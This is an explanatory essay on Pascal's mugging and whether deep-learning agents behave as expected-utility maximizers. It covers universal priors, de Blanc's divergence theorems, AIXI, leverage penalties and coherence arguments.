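# Are deep-learning agents expected-utility maximizers open to Pascal's mugging?

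## Pascal's mugging and the agent it was made for

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An unarmed stranger makes a promise or threat so enormous that a calculating victim hands over money, because even a tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth outweighs the loss. The name comes from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that one should live as if God exists because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs the burdens of piety. Every quantity in the mugging is finite, which makes it harder to dismiss.

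Pascal's mugging matters for artificial intelligence because much theoretical work on AI safety models a capable machine as an expected-utility maximizer, the kind of agent the mugging is meant to exploit. But the systems that companies build are neural networks, and nobody writes a decision rule into them. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the behaviour is good enough. Whether such a system could fall for the mugging depends on how closely it resembles an expected-utility maximizer.

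### The threat and the promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky named and first described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe, which he says is a simulation, to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of that many threes, and four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation to produce a far larger number.

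The mugging works because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only six characters to write. Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner with a universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis a probability of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Magic powers take a long program to specify, so the threat starts out very improbable. But changing the number of people threatened from a thousand to 3↑↑↑↑3 lengthens the program only slightly, while making the stake larger than any physical quantity. Yudkowsky gave the example of a fraction written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

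The standard reply to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who punishes it, so the infinities cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities on the two sides match exactly. Otherwise the stake multiplies any small difference between them, and the product outweighs everything else in the calculation. A commenter under the post made the cancelling argument anyway, asking why refusal should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate, and even a slight difference in probability is enough for the mugging to work.

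Most people would refuse the mugger. Yudkowsky worried about a program that strictly follows its calculations, because it has no separate common sense to overrule the result. As he put it, "An AI is its code." He admitted that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with a promise and left out the computer science. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over tonight. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The wallet holds 10 livres, and the man is far less likely to return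 with 20,000 livres than with 100.

To get round that answer, the mugger offers happiness instead of money. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of it. When pressed for a probability, Pascal allows one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal has already agreed that he values happy days without limit and counts 2,000 of them as twice as good as 1,000. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

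*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that Pascal's mistake was to name a probability before he had heard the size of the promise. It follows the philosopher Peter Baumann, who found it implausible that the probability should be independent of the size. This seems right about the dialogue, but it helps less with Yudkowsky's version, where the reasoner hears the size of the threat first and can then adjust its confidence. In that version, the reasoner's confidence does not fall fast enough as the threat grows.

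### The arithmetic

Round numbers make the parts easier to see. Suppose the mugger asks for 5 dollars and promises to save 10³⁰ lives in return, and the victim gives the promise a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Probability here means a degree of confidence, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards; let each life saved count as one unit. The expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

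EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Paying therefore saves 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, more than the present population of the Earth. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) cites a charity evaluator's estimate that one malaria charity prevents a young child's death for about every 3,710 dollars it receives, so giving the 5 dollars to that charity would save about 0.00135 lives in expectation. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the option with the larger expected value, so it pays the mugger, even though it is almost certain that the money will be lost. It would keep paying until its confidence in the mugger dropped to about 10⁻³³.

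The argument so far relies on putting no limit on the utility of 10³⁰ lives. A utility function (the rule that gives each outcome its number) is unbounded if, for any number, some outcome scores higher, and bounded if there is a ceiling. Suppose the victim counts lives one for one up to a ceiling of 10¹² and gives no weight to any beyond that. The promise is then worth at most 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸ lives, far less than 5 dollars could do elsewhere, so the victim refuses. But at this probability, the victim would still pay if the ceiling were above about 10¹⁷ lives. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes the general point that a bounded agent with a very high ceiling can still make choices that look fanatical.

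Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's technical sense, is the view that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for sure. An agent that maximizes expected utility with an unbounded utility function is fanatical in this sense, because there is always a *V* greater than *v*/ε, which makes ε*V* greater than *v*.

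Wilkinson defends fanaticism, and the view is surprisingly hard to avoid. Kosonen describes a dying person with one year left, to whom the devil offers ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. That looks like a good trade. So does the next offer, a hundred years with probability 0.999², and the one after that. After some 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, having passed up ten billion years at a probability above 0.99. Anyone who rejects the end of this sequence has to say which trade was bad, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. These arguments are about what an agent ought to prefer, so they don't settle the factual question of what a particular machine does prefer.

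The St. Petersburg game, a much older puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, extends the same arithmetic to infinity. Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on flip *k*, the player receives 2ᵏ units of utility. The probability of stopping at flip *k* is 2⁻ᵏ, so each possible stopping point adds 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many stopping points, so the expected utility is infinite, although every prize is finite and the player wins 4 units or less three times out of four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes how Gabriel Cramér made the expectation finite in 1728 by capping the value of the prizes. With a cap of 2⁴⁰ units, about a trillion, the first forty stopping points contribute 40 and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the expected utility is 41.

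In the St. Petersburg game, the prizes grow exactly as fast as their probabilities shrink, so no single prize dominates the expected value, which is infinite only because there are infinitely many prizes. Pascal's mugger offers only one prize, so it must be large enough to more than make up for its low probability.

### Trained systems and calculating ones

Bostrom's Pascal explicitly maximizes expected utility. He assigns probabilities and utilities to outcomes, uses them to calculate the expected utility of each action, and chooses the action with the highest. It is not obvious that deep learning produces any agent that does this.

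A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network produces an output, and an algorithm compares it with what the designers wanted and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model is a large network that can write because it has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and they train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

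Some of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The system's policy maps what it observes to what it does, and in a deep-learning agent the policy is a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states that the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and notes that this is a case of maximizing expected utility.

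It is tempting to conclude that a trained agent must be an expected-utility maximizer, since that is what it was trained for. But the expectation in the formula is a standard by which the designers judge policies. The policy itself takes in an observation and puts out an action, and nothing in the definition requires it to contain a probability, a utility or a sum. (The learning algorithm doesn't have the true expectation either. The environment's probabilities are usually unknown, so it has to work from rewards the system actually collected.)

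A system can act like an expected-utility maximizer without being open to Pascal's mugging, and a thermostat is an example. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this example, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thermostat can be described as a reactive device that starts the heating when the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent whose goal is to keep the room close to the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. If its utility is minus the difference between the actual and the chosen temperature, it maximizes that utility as well as a switch can. It is therefore an as-if maximizer, a system whose choices fit the maximization of some expected utility, whatever goes on inside. It can't be mugged because it has no input that could receive a mugger's promise.

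Orseau and colleagues also discuss a more interesting case, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. This network plays at a high level even without the search procedure that normally accompanies it. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. Yet the network is purely reactive, taking a board position as input and returning a move.

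*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out that as-if descriptions are also rarely unique. If we add an enormous bonus for saving 10³⁰ lives to the thermostat's utility function, the new function fits the thermostat's behaviour exactly as well as the old one, because nothing the thermostat does affects those lives. So even a perfect fit to everyday behaviour gives us almost no evidence about how a system would respond to a mugger. To predict that, the function also has to fit the system's choices when probabilities are very small and stakes are very large.

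Theoretical writing on AI often avoids this difficulty by assuming that agents maximize expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls this the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in the AI safety literature, and stresses that it is compatible with any final goals. Under that assumption, Pascal's mugging applies directly to machines. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an AI that values only paperclips and a blackmailer who threatens to eradicate them throughout an infinite universe. The AI gives in even if the probability that the threat is credible is only 10⁻¹². The conclusion follows only for a machine that already reasons like Bostrom's Pascal.

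### Three conditions

For a mugger to be sure of winning by raising the stakes, his victim has to meet three conditions.

1. Its probabilities shrink more slowly than the stakes grow. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* works through the possibilities. If confidence falls more slowly than the promise rises, a mugger who meets a refusal just names a bigger number, and some number will do. If confidence falls in proportion or faster, an agent that refused the small offer will refuse the large one too. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this kind, which LessWrong's entry on the problem summarizes: hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* other people, so the probability of being that person should fall by a factor of about *N*. In the 5-dollar case this cuts 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, and the expected number of lives saved drops from ten billion to 10⁻²⁰.

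2. Its utility has no bound. With a ceiling, the mugger runs out of things to offer. He may still succeed against an agent whose ceiling is very high or whose confidence in him is generous, but he can no longer count on finding a winning bid.

3. The resulting expectation governs its choices. An explicit maximizer meets this condition by construction. An as-if maximizer meets it only if its behaviour keeps tracking the expectation out where the probabilities are minute and the stakes vast. Some theorists expect capable agents to end up there whatever their origins, on the strength of coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices fit no expected utility will accept sure losses or dominated plans.

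Handing over the 5 dollars is not by itself evidence that a system meets these conditions. In a Pascal's mugging, the agent pays because the promised stake is so large. A language model might instead pay because its training rewarded agreeableness, or because the victim pays in the stories it learned from, and it might then pay just as readily for a promise of ten lives as for one of 10³⁰.

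## Why a universal prior and unbounded utility make expected utility diverge

Yudkowsky framed the mugging for a reasoner with a universal prior. Theorists have good reason to start from such a prior, because a machine that might face any environment needs some degree of confidence in every possible explanation before it sees any evidence. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how to assign these degrees of confidence. But if the machine's utility function is unbounded, this prior makes the expected utility of every option infinite or undefined.

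### How the universal prior works

In Solomonoff's scheme, a hypothesis is any program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print a stream of observations, written in 0s and 1s. A program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program of *L* bits therefore has weight 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves the weight. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

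Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, gives the formula for the probability that the observations will begin with a string *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

Many programs print *x*, but the shortest ones contribute the most, so the formula is a version of Occam's razor.

After each observation, the reasoner eliminates every program that predicted something else and scales up the weights of the rest. Suppose a 10-bit program prints 01010101 and continues the pattern forever, while a 20-bit program prints the same eight digits and then only 1s. Both programs fit the first eight digits, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰ times the weight, so between these two the reasoner favors another 0 by about 1,000 to 1. If a 1 appears, the reasoner eliminates the shorter program. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the observations,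 these predictions converge on the true probabilities, and the total expected error is finite even over an infinite run.

### Why the stakes outrun the penalty

A hypothesis that takes 500 bits to state has a weight of 2^(−500), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. That weight makes even a stake as large as the number of atoms in the visible universe, around 10⁸⁰, negligible. But suppose a 500-bit program describes a world in which 3↑↑4 lives depend on the agent. 3↑↑4 has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the weight removes only about 150 of them, so the hypothesis still contributes a number with about 3.6 trillion digits to the expected utility. Changing the 4 to a 5 adds a few bits at most to the program, and the new payoff is 3 to the power of the old one.

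The penalty for complexity is exponential, so the mugger's payoff needs at least two nested exponentials to outgrow it. A googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, is large enough. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that an offer of 10¹⁰⁰ lives would probably fail. The full story behind it, including the physics of the mugger's home universe and his reasons for making the offer, plausibly takes more than 332 bits to specify, so its prior probability would be below 2^(−332), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky would also give odds of less than 1 in 10¹⁸ to the promise of Bostrom's mugger, who offered 10¹⁸ happy days.

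The universal prior includes these programs whether or not a mugger mentions them, so every action has some tiny probability of enormous consequences. Prediction avoids this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. A hypothesis therefore never contributes more to a forecast than its weight, but its contribution to expected utility has no such limit when utility is unbounded.

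### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc turned this worry into a proof. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. It has tried some inputs, it is thinking of trying a new one, *k*, and its utility depends on what comes out. The theorem has three assumptions:

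- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Some computable rule takes any such function's program and returns a positive number that is no larger than the function's probability. The universal prior passes, because a program of *L* bits guarantees its function a weight of at least 2^(−L).
- The utility function is at least as large, in absolute size, as some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded utility function that a program can calculate passes.

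Under these assumptions, the sum for the expected utility of trying *k* does not converge. It always converges for bounded utility functions, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much a short program can do before it stops. If all programs are numbered, B(*n*) is the largest output that any of the first *n* gives on input *k*, ignoring those that never stop. For any computable function *f*, B(*n*) is larger than *f*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*. Otherwise, *f*(*n*) would be at least B(*n*) for every *n* past some point, and a program numbered past that point could compute its own number *n* and output *f*(*n*) + 1. That output would be larger than B(*n*), contradicting the definition of B.

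We can build a hypothesis from the program that achieved the record B(*n*). Under this hypothesis, the environment matches everything the agent has observed, and on any new input it returns an output whose utility is at least B(*n*) in absolute value. The construction is mechanical, so there is a computable function *q* such that the hypothesis has probability at least 1/*q*(*n*). But B(*n*) exceeds *q*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*, and for each of these the probability times the utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A series converges only if its terms approach zero, so the expected utility diverges.

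A steeper complexity penalty doesn't prevent the divergence. The proof works for any penalty computable from the hypothesis's program, so expected utility diverges under a prior that falls as 2^(−2^L), just as it does under one that falls as 2^(−L).

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that alternates forever between acting and perceiving, and must compare policies. If its utility has no upper limit that a program could find, every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. De Blanc doubts the assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family and friends instead of about them. He leaves open whether the result holds for utilities that depend on the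 world itself. He also gives an exception in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded but has a finite expected value, although no program can calculate the utility function.

An undefined expected utility, unlike a very large one, can't be used to rank options. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, for example, comes to 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … and to 1 when grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, and neither total is the right one. An expected utility of +∞ is at least a value, but if all policies have it, they tie. In either case the agent has no grounds for ranking refusal above payment, or staying on the pavement above stepping into traffic. Yudkowsky considers this worse than paying the mugger, and he seems right, since an agent that pays can at least rank its options.

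Comparing two policies by subtracting one sum from the other, hypothesis by hypothesis, still gives a series that fails to converge. The subtraction does cancel the terms from the environments in the 2009 proof, where the utility is enormous but doesn't depend on what the agent does. But a slightly longer program can make the payoff depend on the agent's next action, such as whether it pays the mugger. For such programs, the difference between paying and refusing also has infinitely many terms of about 1 or more, and other programs reward refusal in the same way.

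### How AIXI avoids the problem

The best-known ideal agent with a universal prior is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns from rewards. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, discards those that conflict with its history, and weights the rest by their length. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the choice at step *k* as alternating maxima and sums:

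action = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ

Each maximum runs over the agent's possible actions at one step and each sum over its possible perceptions. The *r*s are the rewards up to the last step, *m*, and ξ is the universal probability of the perceptions given the actions.

The expected reward of Hutter's AIXI doesn't diverge, even though AIXI is an explicit maximizer with a universal prior. Hutter assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, that its lifetime is finite, and that each reward lies between zero and a fixed maximum. He makes these assumptions so that the expectations and the best actions exist. In his illustration, the agent lives for about 2³² steps, or 4.3 billion, and can receive a reward of 0 or 1 at each. A 500-bit hypothesis, with a prior weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, can then add at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ to the expected total. A mugger can still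 promise AIXI 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, but the promise affects AIXI's choice only through the rewards it expects to receive.

Later work keeps utility bounded. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of machine intelligence, which scores an agent across many environments. The definition admits only environments where the total reward stays below 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) drops rewards and lets AIXI pursue any continuous utility function over its history. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of any history determines that history's utility to any desired precision. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions, every such function is bounded, so this generalization does not make AIXI more open to Pascal's mugging.

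Bounding utility doesn't by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter show this with an agent that earns 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*. Its utility never reaches 1, and it always does better by waiting one more step. A bound also doesn't protect AIXI from every threat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes Jan Leike and Hutter's result on a "dogmatic" universal prior, under which AIXI starts out convinced that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. It never learns otherwise, because it never departs from the policy. The threat works because the prior makes it probable, even though the stakes are modest.

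### Changing the prior instead

Some proposals leave utility unbounded and make the probabilities fall faster. To avoid de Blanc's theorem, a prior has to violate his second assumption, so its penalty must depend on the size of the payoff or on something that grows with it.

Hanson's leverage penalty, which divides a hypothesis's probability by the number of people whose fate the agent would control, does depend on the payoff. Yudkowsky explains the counting argument behind it. If at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event, and at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate, then a person picked at random from everyone who ever exists has at most a 100/*N* chance of deciding the fate of *N* others.

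The leverage penalty alone doesn't make expected utility converge. A probability of 1/*N* multiplied by *N* lives is 1 for every *N*, so the sum over infinitely many values of *N* diverges. Yudkowsky therefore also keeps the complexity penalty. Each hypothesis then contributes 2^(−L) × 1/*N* × *N* = 2^(−L), and these contributions add up to at most 1.

*Pascal's Muggle* takes its name from an objection to this prior (Muggles are the people without magic in the Harry Potter books). The mugger promises to save a googolplex lives. When the victim refuses, he tears open the sky and shows an image of himself at a keyboard, ready to press the button. But the victim's prior probability of saving that many lives was one in a googolplex, and overcoming those odds takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Eyes that deliver a megabit per second would supply only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century. The victim's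 neurons are more likely to have rearranged themselves by chance and faked the whole experience, so nothing the mugger could do would be convincing.

Yudkowsky then gives an example without a mugger. A colleague at a physics institute has found simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on what people on Earth do now. An agent with a leverage penalty has to reject the equations however well they fit. This is harder to accept than stubbornly disbelieving a mugger, because the penalty now interferes with ordinary science.

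One of Yudkowsky's replies is that the penalty does little harm at the scale of the known universe. If the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and the roughly 100 billion humans so far decide its fate, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and looking around a room provides far more.

For larger stakes, the penalty and the payoff cancel, so the agent's decision depends only on the evidence. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, the probability of his claim rises from 1/*N* to 10⁹/*N*, and paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. The agent pays, and would pay just as readily if *N* were larger. This is sensible, but Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that pays while believing that paying will almost certainly achieve nothing. The physicist can likewise act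 on the equations without being able to believe them.

Yudkowsky's preferred reply is that a reasoner with limited computing power should sometimes conclude that its prior was wrong. If it gave something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence favoring it by ten billion to one, it should reconsider how it arrived at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ rather than update to 10⁻⁹⁰. The evidence has to be real, so the mugger can't get the same effect by asking his victim to imagine a hole in the sky. Yudkowsky admits that this rule doesn't specify when to abandon a prior or what to replace it with, and he calls the whole problem wide open.

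Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)* calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and changes the decision rule instead. Robbers carry guns because people pay robbers who have guns. Similarly, an agent that pays for bare claims about vast stakes will attract more such claims, so it should refuse. If the sky opens in support of the mugger's claim, the agent should pay, because nobody would stage that for five dollars. A commenter objected that attracting liars does only ordinary, worldly harm, and that without a leverage penalty, the tiny chance that the mugger is honest outweighs any such harm. The objection is correct for an agent that maximizes expected utility with an unbounded utility function. Mowshowitz answered that his reasons extend beyond this world, to other agents who reason as he does, but then the comparison depends on sums of the kind that fail to converge.

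*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a set of draft notes, points out that the counting argument works only if everything with moral worth is also an agent. A hypothesis can include vast numbers of creatures that suffer but never decide anything, and the argument gives no reason to think it improbable that one decision-maker affects them all. Nor does it give a machine that values paperclips a reason to doubt an offer of 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. Yudkowsky's version can cover paperclips by counting points in a network of causes instead of people, but only if the network is finite.

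Another way to change the prior is to penalize hypotheses for running time or memory as well as length. Schmidhuber postulates that everything that takes longer than time *t* to compute has a total probability of at most about 1/*t*, and calls the resulting distribution the Speed Prior. Simulating *N* people takes at least about *N* steps, so the penalty grows with *N*. But it doesn't protect an agent that values the message "3↑↑↑↑3 lives saved" as highly as the lives themselves, because a short, fast program can display that message.

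Avoiding the mugging with a prior that penalizes computation also commits a reasoner to substantial claims about physics that have nothing to do with muggers. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky asked whether such a reasoner should conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less space to compute. Schmidhuber accepts consequences of this sort. He predicts that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far, that apparent randomness in physics comes from some fast algorithm, and that large-scale quantum computers will not work well.

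### What carries over to a finite machine

No real machine meets de Blanc's assumptions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that there are infinitely many universal priors, one for each choice of computer, and that none is computable, so programs can only approach their values step by step. A speed prior is computable but hardly practical. The version in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) takes up to doubly exponential time to calculate. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many hypotheses and give each only a finite utility, so its expected utility is a finite sum of finite terms and always has a value. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gets a similar benefit by assuming a finite environment, which makes the ideal agent computable.

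Considering only finitely many hypotheses removes the divergence, but the total can still depend on the arbitrary choice of where to stop. If the full series doesn't converge, a machine that stops after a million hypotheses may rank its options differently from one that stops after two million. The ranking then depends on how much computing the machine can do, and one or two extreme hypotheses may decide it in both cases.

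The mugging itself requires only one hypothesis whose payoff is large enough to outweigh its low probability. The common 64-bit format for numbers in computers goes up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A machine using it could not store 3↑↑4, but it could store a payoff of 10³⁰⁰ lives and a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which give an expected payoff of 3 × 10¹⁴⁹ lives. The format therefore caps utility, but the cap is far too high to prevent the mugging.

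A finite machine can come across such a hypothesis without searching for it, because the mugger states it. Finding it by a search like that of AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, would take far too long. AIXItl considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*, and its computing time grows as *t* × 2^l. With *l* at 500 bits, that is over 10¹⁵⁰ times *t*, which no computer will ever manage. Once the mugger has stated the hypothesis, however, the calculation is easy. Every number in the earlier 5-dollar example is finite and easy to store, and a machine that does that calculation and acts on the result pays.

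## Whether capable systems must come to act as expected-utility maximizers

For systems that nobody programmed to calculate expected utilities, the worry about Pascal's mugging rests mainly on coherence arguments. These start from the fact that a clever trader can strip certain inconsistent agents of their money, and their conclusion is that capable systems will end up choosing as expected-utility maximizers do.

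### The theorem behind the arguments

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions is an as-if maximizer. The preferences are between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, applies the theorem to machines and treats a preference simply as a disposition to choose one lottery over another. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

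- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** A preference between two things carries over to gambles on them. An agent that prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin toss between an apple and a plum to a coin toss between a pear and a plum.
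- **Continuity.** Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. It will then give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and keep B if the chance is low enough.

The agent's utilities can be worked out from its choices. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, B's utility is the chance of A at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and B. If that chance is 0.7, B has a utility of 0.7, because the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that utilities found this way fit all the agent's other choices between lotteries. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage later proved a version that derives both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

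Utility in this sense summarizes which gambles an agent would take, and the agent need not contain or consult a utility number. For example, the utility of saving 10³⁰ lives depends on the lowest probability of saving them at which the agent would pay 5 dollars.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply a reason by showing that an agent that violates the axioms can be led through a series of choices to a sure loss.

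Cyclic preferences are the simplest case. In the example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No utilities fit these preferences, because the apple's would have to be both higher and lower than the quince's. Suppose the agent will pay 1 cent for any swap it prefers, and starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader gives it a quince for the apple and 1 cent, a pear for the quince and 1 cent, and then the apple for the pear and 1 cent. The agent now has its apple back and 97 cents, and after 33 such rounds it has the apple and 1 cent.

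An agent that foresees the whole sequence of swaps can refuse the first one. Gustafsson (2022) concedes this in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends all four axioms, and constructs other money pumps that also work on agents with foresight.

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose an assistant program looking for a flat for a client has secured one near the client's office for 1,000 dollars a month, and has no preference between that and a flat with a garden. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever flat became 10 dollars cheaper, and this program would still have no preference. The program could swap the office flat for the garden flat, then swap back at 1,010 dollars a month. It would then be paying more for the original flat, without ever having chosen something it liked less than what it held. But its preferences give it no reason to make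 either swap, so a dishonest letting agent can't count on a profit the way the fruit trader can.

### From exploitable agents to coherent machines

Bales traces the application to AI to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and its development to Yudkowsky in 2015. In outline, it runs:

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected utility will accept a sure loss if someone offers it the right series of trades.
2. Advanced AI systems will be too competent to accept sure losses.
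3. So advanced AI systems will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.
4. Knowing this, we can make useful predictions about what they will do.

Bales rejects the first, second and fourth statements, though he thinks weaker versions may be true. The fourth matters most for Pascal's mugging, because the argument is of little use unless we can infer from it whether the system would pay the mugger.

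### Do all non-maximizers face sure losses?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley found that none of the theorems cited by supporters of the first premise establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify which preferences a utility function can represent, and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

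Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also criticizes coherence arguments, replied that a theorem about losses is easy to prove. If an agent has a price for every possible switch from one state of the world to another, and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that having no cycles is far from enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

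*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it to argue for the other axioms. His argument for completeness assumes that options the agent has already passed up are irrelevant to whether its next choice is rational. Thornley suggests that an agent could instead follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has turned down. The program that gave up the office flat at 1,000 dollars would then refuse it at 1,010. Refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the 1,010-dollar flat to the garden flat it already has.

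*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. At each step, the agent considers the plans still open to it and rules out any that it likes less than another. If several remain, it may choose any that was not inferior to another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof extends to uncertain outcomes. If the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end, the proof holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent intends to do afterwards.

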